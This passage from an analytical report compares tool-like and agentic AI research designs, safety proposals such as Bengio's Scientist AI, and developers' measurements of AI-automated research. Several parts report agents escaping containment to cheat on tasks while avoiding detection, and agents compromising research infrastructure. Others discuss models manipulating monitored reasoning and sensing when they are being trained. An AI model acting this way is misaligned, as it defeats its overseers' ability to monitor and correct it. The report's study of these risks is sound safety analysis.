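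A critic could also object that something has to coordinate the services, and that a coordinator which decides what to investigate next is itself an autonomous discovery agent. Drexler grants that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, but replies that an agent would add little once the services existed. How much it would add depends on the research. An ordinary program can coordinate steps whose order is known in advance, but if each result changes what kind of step should come next, people or an agent must supply the judgement.

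### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, tries to remove goals from the part of an AI system that does the reasoning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without acting, and whose training objective does not depend on interacting with the world. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it had $40 million from philanthropic backers. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and named drug discovery among the possible uses.

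*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. If a company writes that its drug shrinks tumours, the training data record that the company made this claim on a certain date. "The drug shrinks tumours" becomes a separate statement of unknown truth, one of several that might explain the company's claim. A component called the Explainer proposes such statements, and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is given all the evidence. A system trained this way should learn to explain what people write, including text full of human goals and deceptions, without learning to imitate it.

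Bengio and colleagues call the second requirement consequence-invariance, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers are also not allowed to choose between two versions by checking which one's predictions came true after release, because that would favour a version that made self-fulfilling predictions.

Separate code, which people can inspect, handles searching and other actions. Before that code releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much the release would increase the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing. For example, if the probability of harm would rise from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would become about ten times higher, which adds about 2.3 to their natural logarithm. If the designers set the limit at 2, the system would withhold the answer.

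Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, among those that random initialisation could produce. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

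Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 20 false assurances of safety, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. In a Predictor with a hidden goal, however, the errors would not be independent, so the argument relies heavily on C being small, meaning that training doesn't happen to favour such Predictors. The theorem assumes this, though Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect it.

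A user can include recent results in a query to the Predictor without waiting for a later training run. This offers a reply to Gwern's point about choosing data, to which the design seems vulnerable because the Predictor learns from a fixed data set. In the search for a melting point, an ordinary program could give the Predictor the measurements so far, get the probability that each remaining temperature is the melting point, and choose the measurement that best divides the range. Bayesian optimization uses probabilities in much the same way. A user could therefore run adaptive experiments with a Predictor that has no goals, using a preset rule to choose each measurement.

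The objection about automatic execution applies here too. A program could repeatedly query the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, and then take that action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from building such an agent, and their proof does not cover the safety of such agents. The check on harmful answers could stop some dangerous actions, but only if whoever builds the agent keeps the check in place.

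The proof also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are a large part of what goes wrong in research. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. That claim compares honest predictors with dishonest ones, so a laboratory can't use it to judge whether an honest predictor would find more drugs than an agent.

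So far LawZero has published more theory than engineering. The 2026 paper specifies what converting the training data must achieve, but does not supply a finished algorithm for doing it. LawZero's *Research* page also describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, and the models could easily identify the sentence. Developers use one of these disturbances in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. This finding is useful for safety, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

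### Which claim each author makes

Recent incidents give the safety claim some support. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. A score-only generator has far fewer opportunities to do this, though it can still exploit a faulty evaluator, and people can still misuse what it finds.

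The clearest argument for rules that favour tools comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In 2025 he argued that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that tools lacking at least one of the three could deliver most of what people want from AI. He would cap the computing power developers can use and hold them strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, with lighter rules for other systems. Under such rules, a company selling a score-only pipeline for chip design would face less legal risk than one selling a general research agent.

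One objection is that any country or company that refused the rules would gain an advantage. Aguirre replies that advanced chips come from very few suppliers, which makes it possible to count and control large computing projects. This helps with the caps but helps less with the gradual changes that turn a tool into an agent, since a laboratory can let a model book its own experiments without buying another chip.

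The computer scientist Boaz Barak has argued that tools and agents will specialise, though he explicitly does not claim that a society restricted to tools would get the same economic benefits. In systems such as GPT-3.5, nearly all the computing power went into learning to predict text from fixed data, and a small amount of further training turned the result into a chatbot. Barak concludes that most of an agent's intelligence comes from a component that is not an agent. Another participant in that discussion replied that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent, and that competition encourages people to do it. Developers have also put much more computing power into reinforcement learning since GPT-3.5, which weakens Barak's conclusion.

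| Author | Are tools safer? | Can they compete? | Could rules or buyers favour them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Yes | Expected tools to be the default in 2012; less confident by 2016 | Suggested security measures against unsafe agents |
| Drexler | Yes, compared with one agent that has open-ended goals | Yes, but the services include bounded agents | Existing law favours human oversight in medicine; competition may favour persuasive advice |
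| Bengio and colleagues | Yes, with a formal argument for the Predictor | Expect it to be very useful for science, without claiming it would match agents | Bengio's 2025 proposal asks policymakers and developers to invest in this path |
| Aguirre | Yes | Tools could deliver most of the benefits | Yes, through computing caps and liability |
| Barak | Not the main point | Does not claim equal economic benefits | Takes no position in this argument |

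Of these authors, only Drexler argues directly that buyers would have little reason to prefer a general agent even without new rules.

### Autonomy in proposing but not in judging

An intermediate view accepts a complex generator. It lets an agent develop candidates by any method but keeps the judging outside the agent's control. LawZero describes Scientist AI in similar terms, as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". Ai and colleagues reached their version of this view by experimentally varying which parts of a search an agent controlled.

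Generating candidates and judging them deserve different treatment because their errors have different effects. A bad candidate wastes one trial, while a bad judgement puts a false result on record that later work may build on. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidates, only one of them good, and the evaluator accepts that one along with 1% of the bad ones. About 11 candidates pass, so an accepted candidate has a 9% chance of being good. Doubling the number of good candidates would raise this chance to 17%, whereas reducing the evaluator's error rate to 0.1% would raise it to 50%.

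These figures assume that the evaluator's mistakes are random with respect to the candidates. An agent that can read or change the evaluator can seek out those mistakes. Even an agent without that access can learn from the scores it receives, so the evaluator also has to be sound.

Critics can reply that judging results is often the harder part of science. A program can verify a circle packing but can't determine whether a new theory of ageing is true and important. Having people judge every result would bring back the delays, while letting the agent judge its own work would remove the separation. To avoid both problems, Drexler would have independent AI systems criticise each proposal, arguing that systems with different tasks and training are unlikely to collude. Bengio and colleagues would use a Predictor with no stake in the outcome to estimate how probable the claim is. Both methods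 could assess claims that have no fixed score, but an experiment would still be needed when the existing evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Fixing the evaluator in advance takes time, and AlphaEvolve's users spent months refining their goals. Letting the agent rewrite the evaluator during a run would be faster, but it would also let the agent lower the standard. A compromise is to treat the agent as a proposal tool for this one job. It can draft a new evaluator and explain what was wrong with the old one, and a person can test the draft on solutions already known to be good or bad before deciding whether to adopt it.

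## What leading AI developers aim for and what they have measured

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use AI to help build their next models, and in 2026 all three published evidence on how much of that work AI can do. They also build systems for the natural sciences, such as Google's AI co-scientist, but most of their evidence concerns research on AI itself. AI research suits agents because most of its experiments are programs, which an agent can write and launch without handling equipment. Agents that still need a lot of help with AI research are therefore unlikely to run a chemistry laboratory alone.

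### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program". The Information reported at the time that OpenAI had focused so heavily on its models' coding ability partly because it hoped to automate research. OpenAI was therefore building agents deliberately, rather than arriving at them by automating one convenient step after another.

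On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal. It defined an automated research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. Under this definition a person still chooses the task and directs the work, so the intern is closer to the bounded services that Drexler expected than to an autonomous discovery agent.

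OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the result. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics". The definition also does not specify how often the system has to succeed. A system that finished one such task in five would fit the words "can carry out" about as well as one that finished nine in ten.

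The 2028 goal can also be read in more than one way. Kahn describes the planned AI researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI more modestly describes a system that would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Under this description, OpenAI could announce in 2028 that it had met its goal even if people still chose every research question.

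OpenAI has sometimes been too cautious in its forecasts. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By October 2026, it had released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

Until June 2026, agents across OpenAI's research organization ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Kahn's article treats this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the figure measures only how long agents ran, including time spent on dead ends.

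OpenAI published newer figures on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table combines these with the earlier figures, taking the November numbers from The Rundown AI's account, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's agent use per day, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
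| Unaided success on tasks of two to four human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Unaided success on tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

The rise from $600 to $2,400 is two doublings in about two months, which fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year for the median researcher. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, so these sums overstate its costs. But they do show how much computing OpenAI was willing to give agents instead of selling it to customers or using it for training.

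OpenAI sorted its agents' output by six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. The company wrote that "people still set our research priorities" and that people also judge which ideas and results to pursue.

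Agents have already removed some waiting, as one would expect from Gwern's argument. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers can now ask an agent immediately instead of waiting for a colleague. This example only concerns waiting for technical help, however, and a person still decided what the experiment was for.

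It is harder to establish whether this activity sped up research. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing supply had also grown a great deal since 2025. The company also expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law predicts.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what the agents were worth to them. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Such surveys are weak evidence of a speedup. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. It objected to the sample size and how the questions were framed, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated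 answers.

### How often the agents succeed alone

Success rates measure autonomy more directly. OpenAI's September report covers January to July and includes tasks in which a person intervened. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The November figures include only tasks that agents finished without help. Between March and October, the unaided success rate doubled for two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

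OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks also changed, which could have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose agents finish 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of difficult coding tasks, and never improve at either. If monitoring grew from 5% of the tasks researchers delegated in March to 43% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46%, the same increase that OpenAI reported. Better models probably explain much of the actual increase, but researchers also learned which tasks to delegate.

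Success rates vary nearly as widely between kinds of task in OpenAI's own data. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the coding for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. An agent that monitors a training run has a fairly clear signal to look for, such as an error or a sudden change in a curve. Inference code has to be both correct and fast inside a large existing system. The average of 46% is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will do on a particular job.

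Longer projects consist of many such tasks. If each two-to-four-hour task succeeded independently 46% of the time, an agent would complete two in a row 21% of the time and five in a row only 2% of the time. OpenAI's 35% success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks is well above 21%, so the agents do better on long tasks than they would if each part succeeded independently. Perhaps they fix their own earlier mistakes, or researchers delegate only the long tasks that suit them. Still, agents that fail 65% of the time on four-to-eight-hour tasks would usually need a person's help at some point in a project of several days.

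Relying on human help need not slow agents' work much. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average. If an agent needs 15 minutes of help in every two hours, one person can keep eight going, and the others can keep working while one waits. A laboratory with several agents per person can therefore gain most of the speed that Gwern expected from removing people, though the limit is then how many agents one person can follow.

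The success rates also come from a biased sample of tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether an agent had succeeded, and its September analysis left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. A bug fix can be tested directly, but a new theory of why a training method fails may take months to judge, so a task like that is more likely to be left out. The figures are therefore most informative about research tasks with a clear test, where a score-only pipeline also has the best chance of competing.

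### Anthropic's estimate of AI-led work

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. To "lead" a task means to complete most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic adopted a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI takes no part, through level 4, where AI leads, to level 5, where AI works with no human involvement. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude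 evaluator assigned the level. More than 90% of the measured work reached at least the level where people and AI collaborate, and none reached level 5.

These levels come largely from Claude's ratings of work in which Claude took part. They also rely on a sample of written records, which probably understates what people contribute, particularly to the choice of direction. If two researchers decide over lunch to abandon a line of work and one then asks Claude to build the alternative, the records will contain the instruction and all of Claude's output but perhaps nothing about the decision.

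Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things. OpenAI counts successes among the tasks its researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic estimates a share of all its research and development, weighted by human working time. If a laboratory delegated a tenth of its work and half of those tasks succeeded, it would report 50% by OpenAI's method, although AI would have finished only 5% of the laboratory's work. Both companies agree that the change during 2026 was fast and that people still supervise.

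Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extended Anthropic's trend and expected Claude to be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this forecast and finds it consistent with other evidence. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) But the forecast rests on only six months of growth. If companies automate the easiest tasks first, as OpenAI's remark about bottlenecks implies, the remaining three quarters of the tasks will be harder to automate than the first.

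### Faster progress at Anthropic, conflicting statements at Google

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

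*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how much this estimate depends on METR's choices. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from other companies reduced the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

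METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. Readers therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust. But the result surprised people who had no wish to exaggerate. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

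Anthropic had been more guarded in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's August risk report described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said it was plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two, and the nonprofit METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

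Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also concluded that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt, covering the report that month, wrote that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it with the faster release schedule. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran on its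 own, and said that people would continue to oversee it.

Both statements could be true. AI might speed up many parts of the work, such as preparing data and finding bugs, without yet shortening the total time from an idea to a better model. A company can also release four variants in five weeks by dividing one large advance into several products. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, though six weeks is a short time for that. A company has reason to be cautious in a safety report, because a finding of rapid acceleration could call for stronger safeguards, and to sound confident in an interview about its products. The October report concerns a defined question, so it deserves more weight than the interview until Google publishes newer measurements.

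### Pauses, delays and monitoring

Agents' actions have also given these companies new reasons to stop work. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while some other research resumed under stronger controls. Between July 20 and August 6, OpenAI used most of the computing for experiments with Astra, its strongest class of models, to test the new safety and security measures.

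OpenAI's account of the following weeks shows that a laboratory can restrict one model and still do nearly as much training overall. On August 7, early evidence of dangerous hacking ability led the company to confine Astra to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing in the analysed workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

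In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described another pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Anthropic delayed its work without any such incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue. As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, deliberately restoring some of the delay that agents had removed.

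So far these delays look small beside the possible gains. OpenAI's two pauses totaled about 25 days. A laboratory working at 1.9 times its old pace would still make 1.77 times its old annual progress if it stopped completely for 25 days of the year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to the risks with isolation, monitoring and delay, and neither went back to systems that only make suggestions.

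The cost could grow if monitoring becomes less reliable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress to be "increasingly" limited by confidence in monitoring, Kahn reports. One of the main monitoring methods is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but Pachocki warns that the newest models can manipulate this text or do without it. A score-only pipeline avoids much of this expense because developers mainly have to isolate the programs it writes and protect the evaluator. In work where both designs perform equally well, this saving could give the pipeline a commercial advantage.

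### What would show real autonomy

An autonomous researcher would choose good research questions by itself. OpenAI's data on planning are only loosely relevant to this ability, because they measure how much text agents produce. A decision that directs a month of work may fit into one paragraph, so planning could matter greatly even if it makes up a tiny share of the text. The interviews in OpenAI's November report are more informative. Researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

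Anthropic tested a smaller choice, the next step in a research session already under way. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that the test used sessions in which the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and that the score is how often the model picked a better step. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A model with worse judgement than the researcher's could still do well on this test, because the researcher's choice was known to be poor in every session. Anthropic cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most. A more direct test would give agents and research teams the same budget, let each choose its own projects, and have experts compare the results without knowing who chose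 what.

A falling number of interventions would also be evidence of autonomy if the tasks stayed the same and people kept looking equally hard for mistakes, but researchers now delegate different work from month to month, and software now does most of the monitoring. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions that the company analysed for August. Other software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review roughly the 50 most serious. With this system, people would intervene less often even if the agents made as many mistakes as before.

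People can also find errors after the agent has finished. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others the same day. A count of interventions during a run would exclude that checking, so a fair measure would include the hours people spend on the results afterwards.

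Faster overall progress matters most commercially, and it can come from better tools as well as from independent agents. Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison of the two. If Claude led 26% of the work and did all of it in no time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. METR's estimates imply that AI raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72. If so, much of the gain came from work that people led with AI's help. The comparison is crude because agents also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, and because benchmark scores measure research progress imperfectly. Still, it suggests that a laboratory can speed up its research considerably before its agents work on their own.

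## Where private investment is going

Large AI developers can pay for research agents out of their own budgets, but a new company has to convince investors that its system will make money. By early December 2026, investors had put about $2.3 billion into four startups building autonomous laboratories or research agents (Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences, Discovery Loop and Warp Sciences). They had put at least $8.2 billion into three companies whose systems mainly predict and design molecules or materials, but Isomorphic Labs received $7.7 billion of that. Without it, the autonomous group would be well ahead. These totals include only completed rounds, because several of the largest figures in the press are amounts discussed in funding talks.

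### Completed rounds and reported talks

Periodic Labs raised $300 million in September 2025 in a seed round, a young company's first major sale of shares. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025). Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, also invested. The company plans to have its AI models operate laboratories where robots mix and heat powders to make new compounds. Its first goal is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than existing ones. Superconductors carry electricity without losing energy as heat.

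In May 2026, Forbes reported that Periodic was well into negotiations for a new round of $500 million or more, which would value the company at $7.5 billion. In mid-2026, the job site TrueUp still listed the 2025 seed round as Periodic's latest, with a $7 billion valuation marked "unannounced", although a gentic.news headline about the Forbes report presented the valuation as settled. The proposed lead investor was AMP, a fund Anjney Midha founded after leaving Andreessen Horowitz. Midha had also written Andreessen Horowitz's public case for the seed investment, so the higher valuation would partly reflect an early supporter's continued confidence.

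Lila Sciences is further along in building laboratories. The company announced in *Announcing Lila’s $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025) that it had closed a $350 million round that October and raised $550 million in total. Its investors include Nvidia's venture arm and Flagship Pioneering. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised on the deal, put the valuation at more than $1.3 billion. Lila is spending the money on autonomous laboratories, which it calls AI Science Factories.

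Lila's larger round is also unconfirmed. Bloomberg Tax's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) described talks in June to raise about $2 billion, with Nvidia's venture arm and California's public pension fund as the main investors. The sources were anonymous, and both Lila and the pension fund declined to comment. Neither Lila nor Periodic appears to have announced since then that its round closed. If both rounds closed on the reported terms, the total for the four startups would roughly double to $4.8 billion, which is still less than Isomorphic has raised.

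The largest completed round among the four went to Discovery Loop, whose experiments so far seem to take place entirely on computers. Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers founded the company in August 2026. Dean announced the $1.2 billion round on December 2 in *Our Seed Round* (2026). Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led it, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also took part. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a plan to automate the whole cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, studying the results and trying again. Agents would run thousands of experiments at once, first on the company's own machine learning and later on medicines and solar energy. Discovery Loop did not disclose a valuation, though Business Insider had reported talks in August at around $10 billion.

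Warp Sciences has the narrower goal of using robots in the United States to make variants of promising drug molecules. Researchers often make hundreds or thousands of variants of a molecule to improve its effect and reduce side effects, and drug companies have long paid Chinese laboratories, especially WuXi AppTec, to do this. *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Warp won't discover drugs itself. Kevin Weil, who previously led OpenAI's science unit, launched the company in October 2026 with $215 million from a group led by Lightspeed, at a valuation of $865 million.

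Some of Warp's appeal therefore has little to do with autonomy. In June the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to a list of companies it links to China's military, although a judge blocked the move in August, and some drug companies worry about sharing sensitive data with Chinese contractors. An American laboratory staffed by human chemists would address both concerns but would probably cost too much, and robots matter here mainly because they might lower that cost. Investors are also backing laboratory automation in China, where MegaRobo raised $200 million in November (Dotson, 2026, *China-based AI robotics biotech firm MegaRobo raises $200M to accelerate scientific discovery*).

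### Why founders want their own laboratories

The founders' main business argument is that experiments produce data nobody else has. Any AI developer can train on the public web, so a company that relies on it has little that a competitor can't copy. Periodic hopes that training on its own results will make its models better at research than models trained on public text. Weil makes the same case for chemistry. He says AI has not yet affected chemistry as much as it has software and mathematics because progress in chemistry depends so much on experiments, and that the models "need to see that data."

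Midha had reached a similar view a year earlier in *Investing in Periodic Labs* (2025), citing as evidence that models which had made remarkable progress in mathematics and code were "still terrible" at physics and chemistry. Slow feedback would explain the difference, since a program can check a proof or run code in seconds, whereas someone has to make a new compound before anyone can measure it.

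This is a good argument for owning a laboratory, but it doesn't establish who should choose the experiments. A company could test 10,000 compounds on a plan fixed in advance and still own all the results. It could then sell the results or use them to train a proposal tool. Leash Biosciences has built a business on such data. Pennic (2026), in *Leash Biosciences Raises $11M to Expand Automated Lab for AI Drug Discovery*, reports that the company has collected 44 billion experimental measurements and offers virtual environments for training scientific agents. Other companies can therefore use experimental data to improve their agents without owning a laboratory.

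The case for autonomy also depends on the claim that a model must act on each result before it can make discoveries. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a co-founder of Periodic, makes this claim. According to Contrary Research, he argues that even the smartest people iterate many times before they discover anything, and that a language model that cannot test its ideas against reality "won't discover science". His argument is close to Gwern's point about choosing what to learn from, and it has the same gap, since a system following a preset rule can also repeatedly test against reality.

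Proprietary data may also be a less durable advantage in science than in other businesses, because anyone who repeats a sound measurement should get the same answer. If a company spends $10 million measuring 100,000 compounds and only 1,000 of the results matter, a competitor that learns which 1,000 from patents or papers could repeat those measurements for about $100,000. The advantage should therefore last longest where each experiment is expensive or hard to reproduce.

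Data ownership is a separate problem for a contract laboratory. A drug company that hesitates to share its molecules with a Chinese contractor may not want an American one to train models on them either. Warp's chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves, which will record how they carry out a reaction as well as which molecule it produces. Warp might partly avoid the ownership problem by reusing the recordings of technique while keeping each customer's results separate.

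### The money behind design systems

Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that designs drugs, raised far more than any of the laboratory startups. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on November 17 that it had completed a $5 billion round led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. It had raised $600 million in March 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Isomorphic didn't disclose its valuation, which Bloomberg had reported would be about $50 billion.

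Its core system, IsoDDE, is a collection of models that predict how molecules behave in the body, such as how tightly a compound will bind to the protein it is meant to affect. Chemists use these predictions to decide which candidates are worth the expense of making and testing in the laboratory. In this use, IsoDDE is therefore mostly a proposal tool, though much more specialized than a chatbot.

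Isomorphic plans to spend the $5 billion on IsoDDE, new models of biology, computing and other infrastructure, and preparing its drug candidates for clinical trials, so only part of the money is an investment in proposal tools. The company also combines its prediction models with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems. It is unclear how much those agents decide, but Isomorphic evidently doesn't regard agents and design models as alternatives.

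Investors in Isomorphic are also buying a share in future drugs. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wants "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year" (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). A company that takes its own drugs into trials needs a great deal of capital, whether people or agents designed them. Lila has chosen to avoid this expense. Its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, told Reuters that partners would run the clinical trials and scale up any new energy technology (Hu, *Superintelligence Startup Lila Science Scores $1.3 Billion Valuation*). So part of the difference between Isomorphic's funding and Lila's comes from how much of the drug business each wants to own.

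Smaller design companies have raised amounts closer to those of the laboratory startups. Chai Discovery, which designs antibodies, raised $400 million in July 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed antibodies reach Big Pharma*). CuspAI, which builds models for materials science, raised $100 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $520 million, according to a person who spoke to Fortune (2025).

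Several investors have backed companies in both groups. Andreessen Horowitz led Periodic's seed round and joined Isomorphic's latest funding round. Alphabet has invested in Isomorphic and Discovery Loop, and Nvidia or its venture arm has invested in Periodic, Lila and CuspAI. These investors may be hedging, but the two kinds of company can also complement each other, since someone has to make and test the molecules that a design model suggests. A better design model could bring more business to a laboratory like Warp's, and cheaper testing would make a design model more useful.

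Score-only pipelines barely appear in these totals, largely because of who owns them. AlphaEvolve belongs to Google, which sells access to it through Google Cloud and can pay for its development from its general budget, so no venture investor has had to value it. The customer supplies the evaluator, so Google doesn't need a laboratory or a stock of experimental data for each problem, and a business of this kind can be profitable without a billion-dollar funding round.

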